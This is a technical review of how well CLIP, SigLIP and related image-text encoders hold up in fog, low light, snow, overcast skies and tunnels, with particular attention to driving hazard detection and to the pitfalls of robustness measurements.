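Effective robustness is the accuracy a model has in the target condition beyond what its clean accuracy would predict. Taori and colleagues plotted the accuracy of many ImageNet models before and after a shift and found that the points lie close to a straight line, once both axes use the logit scale, $\operatorname{logit}(x)=\ln\frac{x}{1-x}$. The line gives a predicted accuracy $\beta(x)$ for every clean accuracy $x$, and the effective robustness of a model is

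$$\rho=\mathrm{acc}_{\text{target}}-\beta(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{source}}),\qquad \operatorname{logit}\beta(x)=w\operatorname{logit}(x)+b.$$

The paper's two example models have clean accuracies of 80% and 90%. If the line has $w=1$ and $b=-0.6$, the first model should reach 69% after the shift but reaches 75%, so its effective robustness is about +6 points. The second should reach 83% but reaches 76%, so its effective robustness is about −7 points.

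A training method can yield positive effective robustness and still make a model less accurate. One family of methods gave an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on a test with video frames but lowered accuracy on those frames by an average of 8.5 points.

The line also has to be fitted separately for each condition. In *Dataset Interfaces*, Vendrow, Jain and colleagues (2023) generated pictures of ImageNet objects in 23 altered conditions. They found that improving clean accuracy raised accuracy less under lighting changes, such as dusk, than under background changes, such as grass.

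A more serious problem is the choice of clean images. CLIP's reputation for robustness rests on comparisons that used ImageNet as the clean test, although CLIP had not trained on ImageNet. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) compared CLIP models trained on Flickr photographs with ImageNet models. The Flickr models looked more robust when ImageNet was the clean test, but the ImageNet models looked more robust when the clean test was held-out Flickr photographs. A model tends to score low on a clean test that doesn't match its training data, so the line predicts a low accuracy after the shift, which the model easily exceeds.

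Shi and colleagues therefore predicted accuracy from two clean tests at once, one for each source of training data. For CLIP models trained on pairs from the LAION web collection, the average effective robustness fell from 5.96 points to zero. They didn't test changes in weather, but the same problem exists in driving. If the clean test is BDD100K's clear daytime images, the predicted accuracy in fog will be high for a detector trained on those images and low for zero-shot CLIP. CLIP could then look robust to fog only because it is mediocre on clear days. Correcting for this requires a clean test that matches each model's training data, and outsiders can't build one for OpenAI's CLIP or Google's SigLIP because their training data are private.

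In *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models*, Tu, Deng and Gedeon (2024) measured the effective robustness of 84 CLIP models to ten individual visual factors. CLIP models did better than ImageNet models on six of them, including colour and texture, and worse on pose and partly visible objects. The study included only factors with enough test images, and lighting was not among the ten.

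### When something other than the weather changes

Vendrow and colleagues also show that a test can be badly misleading when two things change at once. They used Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, to generate images of a plate in the grass, then tested a conventional classifier trained on ImageNet on them. The classifier recognised the plate in 2% of the images, which would suggest that grass makes plates extremely hard to recognise.

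But ImageNet's plates usually have food on them, and nearly all the generated ones were empty. To separate the effects of grass and emptiness, Vendrow and colleagues used ImageNet's own plate photographs to teach Stable Diffusion a new "word" for that kind of plate. Pictures made with this word resembled the originals, and the classifier recognised 90% of them. Accuracy fell to 75% when they changed only the background to grass, and to 6% when they only asked for empty plates. They also photographed a real plate with and without food, on a table and in grass, to confirm that emptiness was the cause.

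Driving data have the same problem. The overcast images in a collection may come from different cities than the clear ones, with different roads and traffic. For example, a detector might find 80% of the cars on motorways and 60% of those in city streets, under both clear and overcast skies. If 40% of the cars in the clear images and 70% of those in the overcast images are in city streets, it finds 72% of the cars in the clear images and 66% in the overcast ones. The six-point drop is due entirely to the larger share of cars in city streets.

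Computing accuracy separately for each road type, then averaging the results with the same weights for both sky conditions, corrects for differences in the mix of roads. This method works only for recorded differences, and it doesn't work for tunnels at all. BDD100K doesn't assign tunnels a road type, so its tags don't even show which open road would be a fair comparison.

### How many images are enough?

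Accuracy on a few images is partly luck. If a model is right on a share $p$ of $n$ independent images, the 95% margin of error is about

$$\pm\,1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

For 70% accuracy on 130 images, the 95% margin of error is 7.9 points, so the true figure could easily be anywhere from 62% to 78%. Halving the margin takes four times as many images. At the same accuracy, the margin would be 2.6 points on the 1,239 overcast images in BDD100K's validation set, about 9 on the 101 images in *Foggy Driving*, and 25 on the 13 foggy images in BDD100K's validation set.

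The formula is unreliable when accuracy is close to 0 or 100%. If a model gets all 13 foggy images right, the formula gives a margin of zero, even though the model could still get other foggy images wrong. The Clopper-Pearson method, which Taori and colleagues used for their error bars, uses exact probabilities and gives a range of 75% to 100% here.

A difference between two scores is harder to establish than a single score. If a model scores about 70% on 130 clear images and on 130 tunnel images, the margin of error on the difference is about 11 percentage points. Comparing two models on the same images is more precise, because only the images on which they disagree affect the difference. If, out of 130 images, model A is right on 12 that B gets wrong and B is right on 2 that A gets wrong, A leads by 7.7 points with a margin of error of 5.5, so the lead is probably real.

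Even these margins are too narrow for driving data. Fifty frames from one foggy drive show much the same road and the same fog, so they may provide only as much information as a few independent images. Testing many conditions also makes false differences more likely. If a model copes equally well with 20 conditions, there is about a 64% chance that at least one will look significantly worse or better by luck.

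### Simulated weather against real weather

Simulating bad weather gets around the shortage of images, but the results are useful only if they carry over to real weather. Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, using models trained on Cityscapes to assign a class to every pixel of a street scene. They compared the models' scores on artificially corrupted Cityscapes images with their scores on real bad-weather images from ACDC.

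| Simulated corruption | Real condition in ACDC | Correlation across models |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | All conditions | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that simulated corruptions are a reliable stand-in for real ones overall, though not for every condition. Scores in simulated fog have a correlation of only 0.349 with scores in real fog, so they account for only about 12% of the variation. Scores on pictures with frost pasted onto them were a better guide to scores in real fog.

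Agnihotri and colleagues tested the simulated fog that Hendrycks and Dietterich designed, a random cloud texture that does not depend on distance. They did not test *Foggy Cityscapes*, where the fog thickens with distance as real fog does, so their result doesn't discredit all simulated fog. The low figure for night is even less surprising, because the standard brightness corruption makes pictures lighter.

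Even a high correlation shows only that models keep roughly the same ranking, which they could do while losing 5 points in simulated snow and 30 in real snow. Taori and colleagues found a much weaker correlation, 0.24, between effective robustness to simulated corruptions and effective robustness to a natural shift. That shift was a newly collected set of ordinary ImageNet-style photographs, so the result is a reason for caution about general claims of robustness more than about weather.

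Judging realism by eye is also only a partial solution. *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* (2026) notes that driving research has no widely accepted numerical measure of how realistic fog is, and relies on human judgements instead. In *Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images* (2026), a jury of AI models assessed clear-day photographs that image editors had turned into bad-weather scenes. The jury accepted 92.5% of the snow scenes from the best editors and 91.7% of real snow photographs. With only 40 real photographs per condition, that difference is not meaningful. The jury also rejected one in twelve real snow photographs, so its acceptance can't certify that the edited ones are realistic.

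Severity labels can be wrong even when a test uses real water. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (Xia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements from an outdoor rain machine for testing car sensors. Settings of 10, 25 and 50 mm per hour produced about 8.7, 17.4 and 31.2 mm per hour, so a car that passed the 50 mm test had faced less than two-thirds of the labelled rainfall.

### Test images in the training data

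A model trained on billions of web pictures may have seen the test images before. For CLIP, Radford and colleagues ran a duplicate detector over their test sets and compared accuracy on all images with accuracy on those with no duplicate in the training data. The median overlap was 2.2%, the average 3.2% and the highest 21.5%. They acknowledge that the comparison is imperfect, because the duplicated images may also be easier or harder than the rest.

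Estimates of overlap between training and test images depend heavily on what counts as a match. *Dynamic Multimodal Evaluation with Flexible Complexity by Vision-Language Bootstrapping* (2024) counts a test image as contaminated if its CLIP similarity to some training image reaches 0.9, and reports rates of up to 84%. Two different photographs of similar streets might well pass that threshold. *Aligning Forest and Trees in Images & Long Captions* (2026) describes a stricter check, in which people inspected 1,195 candidate pairs flagged by software. Only 15 of 25,417 test images were real duplicates, and removing them changed average retrieval scores by at most 0.02 points.

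Exact copies are therefore probably a small problem for most tests, but weather tests are more exposed when researchers take images of rare conditions from the web, as Sural and colleagues did. A web-trained model is most likely to have seen those pictures, and the overlap could make it look robust. If the training data included the clear originals but not their simulated foggy versions, overlap would instead exaggerate the loss from fog. Testing on images published after the model was trained reduces these risks. ACDC came out after CLIP, so the original CLIP can't have trained on its published images, though later models may have.

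### Finding the conditions in which a model fails

All these measures assume that the tester already knows which condition to test. Csurka, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *What could go wrong?*, use the embeddings of an image-text model to search for the conditions in which another model fails and describe them in words. Their method has five steps:

1. Sort the test images into easy and hard ones by how confident the driving model is, which requires no labels.
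2. Embed the images with OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, group similar ones into clusters, and average the embeddings in each cluster.
3. Compare each average with the embeddings of a prepared list of sentences, such as "An image taken at night".
4. For each hard cluster, find the most similar easy cluster and keep three sentences that fit the hard one better.
5. Pool the sentences from all the hard clusters.

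The fourth step guards against confounding. If a hard cluster shows city streets at night and its easy neighbour shows city streets by day, the step removes "city" and keeps "night".

Csurka and colleagues tried three ways of making this comparison, plus a simpler version that keeps only the best-fitting sentences. They used a model that labels every pixel in an image. It was trained on Cityscapes and tested on images from three other driving datasets, WD2, IDD and ACDC. To check the results, they counted a sentence as a true failure condition if the model did clearly worse than average on the images the sentence describes.

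Tunnels were a true failure condition in all three collections. All four versions found them in WD2 and ACDC, but only one did in IDD. There is little other direct evidence that tunnels are hard for a driving model, and the model tested here was a conventional one. "Dull weather", the published example sentence closest to describing an overcast sky, was a true failure condition only in WD2, where all four versions found it.

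The method did worse with fog. No version reported fog in IDD, where it was a true failure condition. All four reported it in ACDC, where it narrowly missed the definition of a failure. That definition is relative to the collection's average, and ACDC consists largely of night and bad-weather images, so a model can do badly in fog there without doing much worse than usual. Night was a true failure condition in ACDC, but all three versions that compare against easy clusters missed it because the nearest easy clusters also contained night images.

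The method can find only conditions that are described in its list of sentences and that OpenCLIP can recognise. A longer list isn't always better. When a language model wrote the list, it included near-synonyms such as "enigmatic night" and "miraculous midnight", which competed for the three places per cluster. A sentence about tunnels also identifies where the model fails but not why. The cause could be the lamps, the missing sky or the unfamiliar walls, and separating these would take pictures of the same tunnel in which only the lighting changes.

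## How much do the models lose in bad weather and poor light?

In simulated fog, CLIP loses 2 to 21 percentage points of accuracy on ImageNet photographs, depending on the model version and probably on how thick the fog is. On road scenes, simulated fog changes about 11% of its answers about whether there is a hazard, and simulated darkness changes about 15%. Almost all of this evidence comes from pictures altered with software.

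### CLIP as a hazard detector

Richards (2026), in *Task-Aligned Stability Analysis of Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving Hazard Detection*, used CLIP without any further training to decide whether a driving image shows a hazard. The model compares the image with six descriptions of hazards, such as "a pedestrian crossing the road", and five descriptions of harmless scenes, such as "a clear lane ahead". The hazard score is

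$$\Lambda=\max_{h\in H}\,u\cdot g_h-\max_{n\in N}\,u\cdot g_n .$$

Here $u$ is the embedding of the image, $H$ and $N$ are the sets of hazard and harmless descriptions, and $g_h$ and $g_n$ are the embeddings of single descriptions from those sets. The score is the similarity of the best-matching hazard description minus that of the best-matching harmless one, and a positive score means "hazard". For example, similarities of 0.24 and 0.22 give a score of 0.02.

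Richards took 2,000 images from BDD100K's validation set and corrupted each in seven ways at five severities. A verdict flips when the corruption changes the sign of the score.

| Corruption | All flips | Hazard to no hazard | No hazard to hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motion blur | 24.2% | 20.1% | 4.2% |
| Occlusion (part of the image masked) | 17.8% | 2.5% | 15.3% |
| Gaussian blur | 16.2% | 13.5% | 2.7% |
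| Low light | 15.4% | 12.0% | 3.4% |
| Fog | 10.8% | 5.1% | 5.8% |
| JPEG compression | 10.8% | 10.2% | 0.7% |
| Downsampling | 5.9% | 4.1% | 1.8% |

In low light, the models mostly err by missing hazards, while in fog they miss hazards and raise false alarms about equally often. A missed pedestrian is usually worse than a false alarm, so the practical difference between low light and fog is larger than their flip rates suggest. Motion blur degrades performance more than either, and it often accompanies low light in real driving because cameras need longer exposures at night.

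Richards calls the two kinds of flip false negatives and false positives, but the experiment has no hazard labels and compares each classification only with CLIP's classification of the unaltered image. If CLIP wrongly classified an empty road as hazardous and darkening the image reversed that, the correction would count as a false negative. The balance between the two directions also depends on how many images CLIP classified as hazardous before they were altered, which Richards doesn't report. But all seven corruptions used the same images, so the starting mix alone can't explain the contrast between fog and low light.

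Richards also doesn't say whether these rates average over the five severities or refer to one of them. The low-light images had between 80% and 20% of the original brightness. For fog, the paper gives a density from 0.15 to 0.75, which doesn't translate into a visibility in metres. Since BDD100K contains many night images, some of the "clean" pictures were presumably dark already.

The wording of the descriptions may explain some of fog's false alarms. Two of the five harmless descriptions contain the word "clear", and people wouldn't normally call a foggy road clear even when it is empty. At the highest severity, fog changed which harmless description fitted best in 26.6% of images and which hazard description fitted best in only 5.4%. This is weak evidence for that explanation, because low light produced almost the same pattern but few false alarms.

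### Does a bigger change in the embedding mean a bigger risk?

Many robustness studies measure how far a corruption moves an image's embedding. Richards compared this distance, the embedding drift, with the change in the hazard score, called the margin drift. If $u'$ is the embedding of the corrupted image and $\Lambda'$ its score, they are

$$\Delta=\lVert u-u'\rVert,\qquad D=\lvert\Lambda-\Lambda'\rvert .$$

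Embedding drift limits margin drift. The derivation assumes that the corruption doesn't change which hazard description and which harmless description fit best. Call them $h^*$ and $n^*$. The two maxima then drop out of the score:

$$\Lambda=u\cdot(g_{h^*}-g_{n^*}),\qquad \Lambda'=u'\cdot(g_{h^*}-g_{n^*}).$$

Subtracting one from the other gives

$$\Lambda-\Lambda'=(u-u')\cdot(g_{h^*}-g_{n^*}).$$

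By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the dot product of two vectors is never larger than the product of their lengths. Therefore

$$D\le L\,\Delta,\qquad L=\lVert g_{h^*}-g_{n^*}\rVert .$$

The assumption often fails. In the strongest fog, the best harmless description stayed the same in 73.4% of images, so the assumption fails for at least a quarter of them. Under motion blur, the best hazard description stayed the same in only 30.6%. Richards concludes that the bound is not guaranteed to hold when the assumption fails.

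Defining $L$ as the largest distance between any hazard description and any harmless one restores the bound. For every such pair, $u\cdot(g_h-g_n)$ can then change by at most $L\Delta$. To get the hazard score, we take the smallest of these values over the harmless descriptions for each hazard, then the largest of the results over the hazards. If no value in a set changes by more than $L\Delta$, neither its smallest nor its largest value can, so the score also changes by at most $L\Delta$, whichever descriptions fit best.

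However, the bound is too loose to be very useful. Richards estimated $L$ at between 0.70 and 1.10, depending on the descriptions. In the data, margin drift stayed below roughly 0.05 to 0.07 times the embedding drift, less than a tenth of what the bound allows. Margin drift would reach the bound only if the embedding moved exactly along the line between the two descriptions, but the measured movement is almost at right angles to that line.

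If an image has a score of 0.02 and $L$ is 0.7, the bound rules out a flip only when the embedding drift is below 0.029, which means that the clean and corrupted embeddings have a cosine similarity above 0.9996. Hardly any visible change of weather would keep the similarity that high. With the observed slope of about 0.06, a similarity above 0.94 would be enough, but that slope comes from seven corruptions on one dataset and is not guaranteed to hold for others.

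Within these limits, embedding drift predicts margin drift only moderately well. The rank correlation between them would be 1 if images whose embeddings moved further always had larger changes in score, and 0 if there were no such tendency. It was 0.71 for JPEG compression, 0.55 for low light, 0.35 for fog and 0.27 for occlusion. In fog, the ranking by embedding drift accounts for only about 12% of the variation in the ranking by margin drift. A developer who checked only that foggy embeddings stay close to clear ones would miss many of the images whose verdicts change.

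In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) made several altered versions of each photograph and measured the radius of the smallest ball that encloses all the versions' embeddings. Average accuracy fell roughly linearly as the radius grew, and a simple regression fitted to half of the images predicted accuracy on the other half well.

The two results are probably compatible. Averaging over many images cancels out the scatter between individual ones, so embedding drift can indicate how well a model will do on a large group without showing which images it will get wrong. The tasks also differ. ImageNet has 1,000 categories, so a large movement in almost any direction may bring an image closer to a wrong one, while Richards's score changes only with movement between hazard descriptions and harmless ones.

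### Which models cope best on driving images?

In Koddenbrock and colleagues' DeepBench results, ALIGN lost far more accuracy than CLIP when driving images were corrupted, but the two ended up with almost the same accuracy. SigLIP fits the same pattern, with published ratios that imply a drop from about 80% to 70%.

The comparison favours CLIP somewhat, because Koddenbrock and colleagues used its large ViT-L/14 encoder against a base-size SigLIP encoder. They also compared seven versions of CLIP that OpenAI had trained on the same data. In the names below, B and L stand for base and large, the number after the slash is the width of the image patches in pixels, and 336 is the width of the input image, which is otherwise 224. QuickGELU is a slightly different formula inside the network's artificial neurons. Mean corruption error and flip rate are relative to the plain ViT-L/14, and lower is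 better.

| CLIP version | Clean accuracy | Mean corruption error | Mean flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.66 | 1.25 | 1.16 |
| ResNet-101 | 0.66 | 1.27 | 0.97 |
| ViT-B/32 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.74 | 1.01 | 0.75 |
| ViT-L/14 | 0.69 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| ViT-L/14 with QuickGELU | 0.74 | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| ViT-L/14-336 | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.82 |

The ResNets, convolutional networks that slide small filters across the picture, do clearly worse than the Vision Transformers. If the corruptions lowered the plain ViT-L/14's accuracy by two or three points, the ResNets would be right on just under 60% of the corrupted images and ViT-B/32 on about 72%.

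ViT-B/32 comes first, which is surprising for a small model with coarse patches. But it was also the best of the seven on clean driving images, and it did worse than ViT-L/14 on corrupted food and satellite pictures. The driving images are crops of single cars, people, trams and trucks. Many were presumably small and enlarged to fit the model, so finer patches may have captured little extra detail.

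The paper contradicts itself on resolution, saying in one summary that higher input resolution makes the models less robust in every domain and in the detailed discussion that it makes them more robust. The tables support the second claim on corruption error, which falls from 1.00 for the plain model to 0.85 for the 336-pixel model on driving images. But by the relative measure, the 336-pixel model's accuracy dropped 1.64 times as much as the plain model's, so its advantage comes from higher accuracy on uncorrupted images.

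The paper also gives two accuracies for CLIP ViT-L/14 on clean driving images, 0.74 and 0.69. The 0.74 figure matches the QuickGELU version, which is probably the one the paper compares with ALIGN and SigLIP.

None of these scores measures the effect of weather alone, because they average over all the corruptions chosen for driving. DeepBench's list of corruptions also doesn't include fog. Its cloud effect lays a cloud-like texture over the whole picture, which is plausible for a satellite photograph but not for a street under a grey sky.

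### CLIP against supervised models

*Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (Wang, Jia and colleagues, 2024) compared CLIP with supervised models, which learn from images that people have labelled with the test's categories. It tested both on the corrupted ImageNet photographs of Hendrycks and Dietterich. The figures below are for two models with the same ViT-B/16 design, averaged over five levels of severity. The brackets show the share of clean accuracy that each model kept.

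| Condition | Supervised | CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 84.2% | 68.4% |
| Brightness | 78.2% (93%) | 62.3% (91%) |
| Fog | 61.5% (73%) | 51.5% (75%) |
| Snow | 60.5% (72%) | 43.5% (64%) |
| Frost | 59.0% (70%) | 42.7% (62%) |

The supervised model was more accurate in every condition. But in fog, CLIP kept a slightly larger share of its accuracy, and the same was true of the three other designs that Wang and colleagues compared. In snow, the results depend on the design. CLIP's ViT-B/32 was more accurate than its supervised counterpart, at 34.3% to 31.5%, while its ViT-B/16 did much worse than the supervised one.

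CLIP's labels were also less stable than the supervised model's. Wang and colleagues used another of Hendrycks and Dietterich's tests, in which a corruption changes gradually over a sequence of pictures. With the ViT-B/16 design, CLIP's label changed 2.8 times as often as the supervised model's in the snow sequences and 1.7 times as often in the brightness sequences. This may be because many of CLIP's 1,000 descriptions have nearly equal scores.

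The loss in fog varies widely between studies. Wang and colleagues found that CLIP lost 16.9 points with a ViT-B/16 encoder and 21.3 with a ResNet-50. Liu and colleagues, using the larger ViT-L/14 and a similar kind of artificial fog, found a loss of only 2.4 points. Both Vision Transformers scored 68.4% on clean images, so different starting points don't explain the gap. The larger encoder may have helped, but the fog was probably also much thinner. Even within Liu and colleagues' study, the same model lost 3.7 points in fog on photographs of food. A figure for CLIP's loss in fog is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how severe the fog was.

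### Why do studies disagree about whether CLIP is robust?

One reason is the choice of measure, which can reverse the ranking of two models. In the table above, CLIP made 48.5 errors per 100 foggy images and the supervised model made 38.5, so CLIP is worse by corruption error, with a ratio of 1.26. But CLIP lost 16.9 points of accuracy and the supervised model lost 22.7, so CLIP is better by relative corruption error, with a ratio of 0.74.

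The kind of shift matters even more. CLIP's reputation for robustness rests on Radford and colleagues' tests on collections such as sketches and artistic renditions, and Wang and colleagues confirmed its advantage on those collections. CLIP's ViT-B/16 scored 77.8% on artistic renditions, while the supervised model scored 50.9%. In fog, the same supervised model led the same CLIP model by 10 points. CLIP's advantage on drawings of buses, for example, is therefore not evidence that it has an advantage on images of buses in fog.

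Vishniakov, Shen and Liu (2024), in *ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP*, point to a third reason. Their supervised models also beat CLIP on most of the ImageNet robustness tests, and they note that all of these tests use the same 1,000 categories the supervised models were trained on. CLIP would make some of its fog errors in clear air too, because it confuses two breeds of dog or associates a category name with different things than the people who labelled the pictures did. CLIP might do better in a comparison on cars, buses and pedestrians.

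Vishniakov and colleagues also have one of the few results on real photographs with unusual light. People had marked which ImageNet pictures were darker than usual, and the study divided each model's error rate on those pictures by its overall error rate. CLIP had clearly lower ratios than the supervised models. It could still have made more mistakes on the dark pictures, because its overall error rate was 33%, against 14.5% for the supervised model of the same design. For example, if darkness multiplied CLIP's error rate by 1.2 and the supervised model's by 2, CLIP would be wrong on 40% of the dark pictures and the supervised model on 29%.

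For driving, a model's accuracy in fog on the objects that matter is more useful than either ratio. Few developers have to choose between zero-shot CLIP and a network trained on ImageNet's 1,000 categories, so these older results are more helpful for deciding how to compare models than for choosing one to put in a car.

### Newer encoders

Image-text encoders have become much more robust to image corruption since 2021. Researchers can measure this by training a linear classifier on an encoder's embeddings of clean ImageNet pictures and testing it on corrupted ones. *DINOv2* (2023) reports a corruption error of 45.3 (lower is better) for a very large OpenCLIP encoder, and *DINOv3* (2025) reports 30.0 for the largest SigLIP 2 encoder. The two studies may differ in details such as image size. The score also covers all 15 corruptions, so the improvement in fog alone could be larger or smaller.

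DINOv3, the model introduced in the second of these papers, did better still, with the lowest corruption error of all the encoders compared. Like its predecessor DINOv2, it learned from images without captions. In tests by Liu and colleagues, fog also hurt DINOv2 less than CLIP. DINOv2 with a linear classifier lost 0.5 points on ImageNet, while zero-shot CLIP lost 2.4. That comparison is uneven, since the DINOv2 encoder was larger and its classifier had trained on ImageNet.

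Liu and colleagues also measured embedding drift in CLIP and DINOv2 encoders of the same design and size. The embeddings of DINOv2, which is trained without captions, moved less than CLIP's under fog and changes of brightness, but more under frost. Captions may therefore be unnecessary for robustness to fog, though these tests can't show whether captions do any harm.

Tu and colleagues tested SigLIP on somewhat more realistic fog, which takes the distance of objects into account and so thickens towards the background. They averaged accuracy over six corruptions, of which fog was the only kind of weather and camera flash the only kind of lighting. Among base-size encoders, SigLIP scored 38% and CLIP 34%. Among large ones, both scored 46%. SigLIP was also more accurate on their ordinary classification tests, by 9 points for the base size and 3 for the large, so its lead under corruption is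 no bigger than one would expect from a generally better model.

Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Standard Benchmarks*, found SigLIP 2 more robust than CLIP in nearly all of their tests. The tests used real photographs that older networks had misclassified, pictures with misleading text on them, and generated animal pictures designed to cause mistakes. Some prompts for the generated pictures mention fog, but they combine it with other unusual features, such as green dogs wearing clothes, so the results provide hardly any evidence about the effect of weather.

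### Snow and rain that cover the object

Precipitation also hides parts of an object, and many small covered patches are much harder for these models than one large one. In *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification*, van Woerden, Burghouts and colleagues (2025) collected about 50 pictures of each of 18 kinds of military vehicle. They covered between 0 and 100% of each picture with grey, in steps of 5%. The grey appeared as "snow" (dots one to three pixels wide), "rain" (near-vertical streaks) or a solid block that slid in from the left.

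They summarised each model with the normalised area under the curve:

$$\mathrm{NAUC}=\frac{1}{A_0}\cdot\frac{1}{20}\sum_{i=0}^{19}\frac{A_i+A_{i+1}}{2}$$

Here $A_i$ is the accuracy at the $i$-th level of coverage and $A_0$ is the accuracy on the uncovered pictures. The measure is the average accuracy over all levels of coverage as a share of $A_0$. CLIPA and PE-Core are newer CLIP-type models with improved training.

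| Model | Clean accuracy | Snow | Rain | Sliding block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ResNet-50x4 | 34.8% | 38.2% | 32.6% | 72.2% |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 34.8% | 60.0% | 54.7% | 74.8% |
| CLIPA ViT-L/14 | 55.6% | 54.0% | 54.6% | 76.0% |
| PE-Core ViT-L/14 | 81.0% | 60.4% | 62.2% | 78.8% |
| PE-Core ViT-G/14 | 88.5% | 71.4% | 69.3% | 78.6% |

A block that covers a fifth of the picture leaves most patches untouched, and the model can recognise a tank from its visible half, but dots that cover the same share damage practically every patch. Van Woerden and colleagues also mapped which parts of the image influenced CLIP's answer. With rain over 20% of the picture, the influence had already begun to spread from the vehicle to the background. With the sliding block, it stayed on the visible part of the vehicle.

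These patterns are harsher than most weather. Real raindrops are partly transparent, only extreme snowfall hides half of a nearby vehicle, and the average includes levels of coverage at which nobody could identify anything. The ranking of the models is therefore more informative than the percentages. However, PE-Core ViT-L/14 took larger images as input than its CLIPA counterpart, so its lead may not be due to better training alone.

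Van Woerden and colleagues also trained CLIPA ViT-L/14 on images of their vehicles and found that this made it less robust. Training a linear classifier raised clean accuracy to 84.0% in their results table (88.0% in the abstract) but lowered the snow score from 54.0% to 36.0%. Fine-tuning the whole model gave 93.3% on clean images and 44.5% on snow.

Much of this decline comes from dividing by a higher clean accuracy. Multiplying the two figures gives the average accuracy in snow, which is about 30% for the zero-shot model, 30% with the linear classifier and 42% after full fine-tuning. The linear classifier is still weaker than the zero-shot model when 30% of the picture is covered, with 43.1% of images classified correctly compared with 49.1%. The fully fine-tuned model was at least as accurate as the zero-shot model at every level of snow.

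### Are transformers more robust than convolutional networks?

In the occlusion study, CLIP's convolutional ResNet and its ViT-B/16 had the same clean accuracy, but the transformer scored 22 points higher on snow. Transformers also did better in DeepBench, and Liu and colleagues found that transformer embeddings moved less than those of similar-sized ResNets under all nine corruptions. Van Woerden and colleagues suggest that a convolutional network combines neighbouring pixels first, so scattered damage distorts its features early, while a transformer can use information from the whole image from the first layer.

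Tu and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion with their distance-dependent fog. They plotted accuracy under corruption against clean accuracy and found a steeper line for convolutional encoders than for transformers, with the difference growing as the fog thickened. They interpreted the steeper line as greater robustness, but it shows only that gains in clean accuracy carry over more fully to fog. Encoders with a steeper line can still be less accurate in fog than others with the same clean accuracy.

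The two groups of studies probably also tested different convolutional networks. Liu and colleagues, Koddenbrock and colleagues, and van Woerden and colleagues all used OpenAI's ResNets, which follow a 2015 design. Tu and colleagues restricted this test to models trained on LAION data, whose convolutional encoders are mostly the much newer ConvNeXts. Vishniakov and colleagues compared ConvNeXt and transformer versions of CLIP with nearly equal clean accuracy and found them about equally robust on average, with ConvNeXt slightly ahead on dark images. So the old ResNets are a poor choice for bad weather, but there is little reason to avoid modern convolutional encoders.

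### Real fog, overcast skies and tunnels

None of these studies measured how well CLIP or SigLIP recognises objects in photographs of real fog compared with similar photographs in clear air. Agnihotri and colleagues found that other models' results in artificial fog of the kind used on ImageNet are a poor guide to their results in real fog. The losses in real fog could therefore be smaller or larger than those above, and the best model in simulated fog may not be the best in real fog.

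None of these studies measured the effect of overcast skies. The closest substitutes are changes of brightness and contrast, which lowered CLIP's score by 2.1 and 1.1 points in the tests of Liu and colleagues. Wang and colleagues used stronger versions, which lowered it by 6.1 and 20.5 points. Ordinary cloud hides so little that its effect is probably closer to that of the milder versions, so a small loss is a reasonable guess. But neither corruption softens shadows or turns the sky white, and DeepBench's shadow effect adds shadows instead of removing them.

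The same studies contain no tunnel results either, and substitute evidence is harder to find. Richards's low-light corruption darkens every pixel by the same factor, so it doesn't reproduce a tunnel's uneven lamplight or unfamiliar surroundings. The conventional driving model that Csurka and colleagues tested did badly in tunnels, but CLIP may not, because its web training data presumably includes many pictures of them.

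A first test under overcast skies would take little work. Richards's 2,000 images should include about 250 that BDD100K tags as overcast, if the sample was random, and the dataset already has boxes around pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles. Researchers could compare CLIP's answers with those boxes for overcast and clear daytime images from the same types of road, without simulating any images. Tunnels would take more work because the dataset has fewer images of them.

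## Why does training on web data protect against some conditions and not others?

CLIP seems to cope best with the kinds of images that were common in its training data. Researchers have shown this for drawings and sketches by removing them from the data and retraining the model. Nobody seems to have done the same with fog, night scenes or tunnels, so applying the explanation to these conditions means extrapolating from results about art.

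There are four main explanations for CLIP's robustness. The model may learn more from captions than it would from category labels, the size of the training set alone may explain the robustness, the training images may be unusually varied, or some of them may closely resemble the test images. Variety and resemblance are hard to separate, because a varied collection is more likely to contain something close to any given test image.

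### Captions and size

Fang, Ilharco and colleagues tested the effect of captions in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022). They traced 463,622 ImageNet photographs back to Flickr and recovered the titles, descriptions and tags that users had written. They then trained one model on the photographs and this text, using CLIP's method, and another on the same photographs with ImageNet's category labels. On sketches, artistic renditions and photographs from odd angles, the caption model was no more robust than the label model, and both were far less robust than OpenAI's CLIP. Starting the caption model with OpenAI's text encoder raised its accuracy but not its effective robustness, which is its accuracy on shifted images beyond what its accuracy on standard ImageNet images predicts.

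The caption model reached only 31.5% accuracy on ImageNet, so Fang and colleagues ran a second experiment with 15 million Flickr pictures on which CLIP training does produce extra robustness. They took an image encoder trained on these pictures without text, by matching altered copies of the same picture, and fine-tuned it as an ordinary classifier on the 1.7 million pictures whose title or description named exactly one ImageNet category. It reached 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted collections, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for CLIP. Most of the robustness seems to come from the Flickr pictures rather than the language training.

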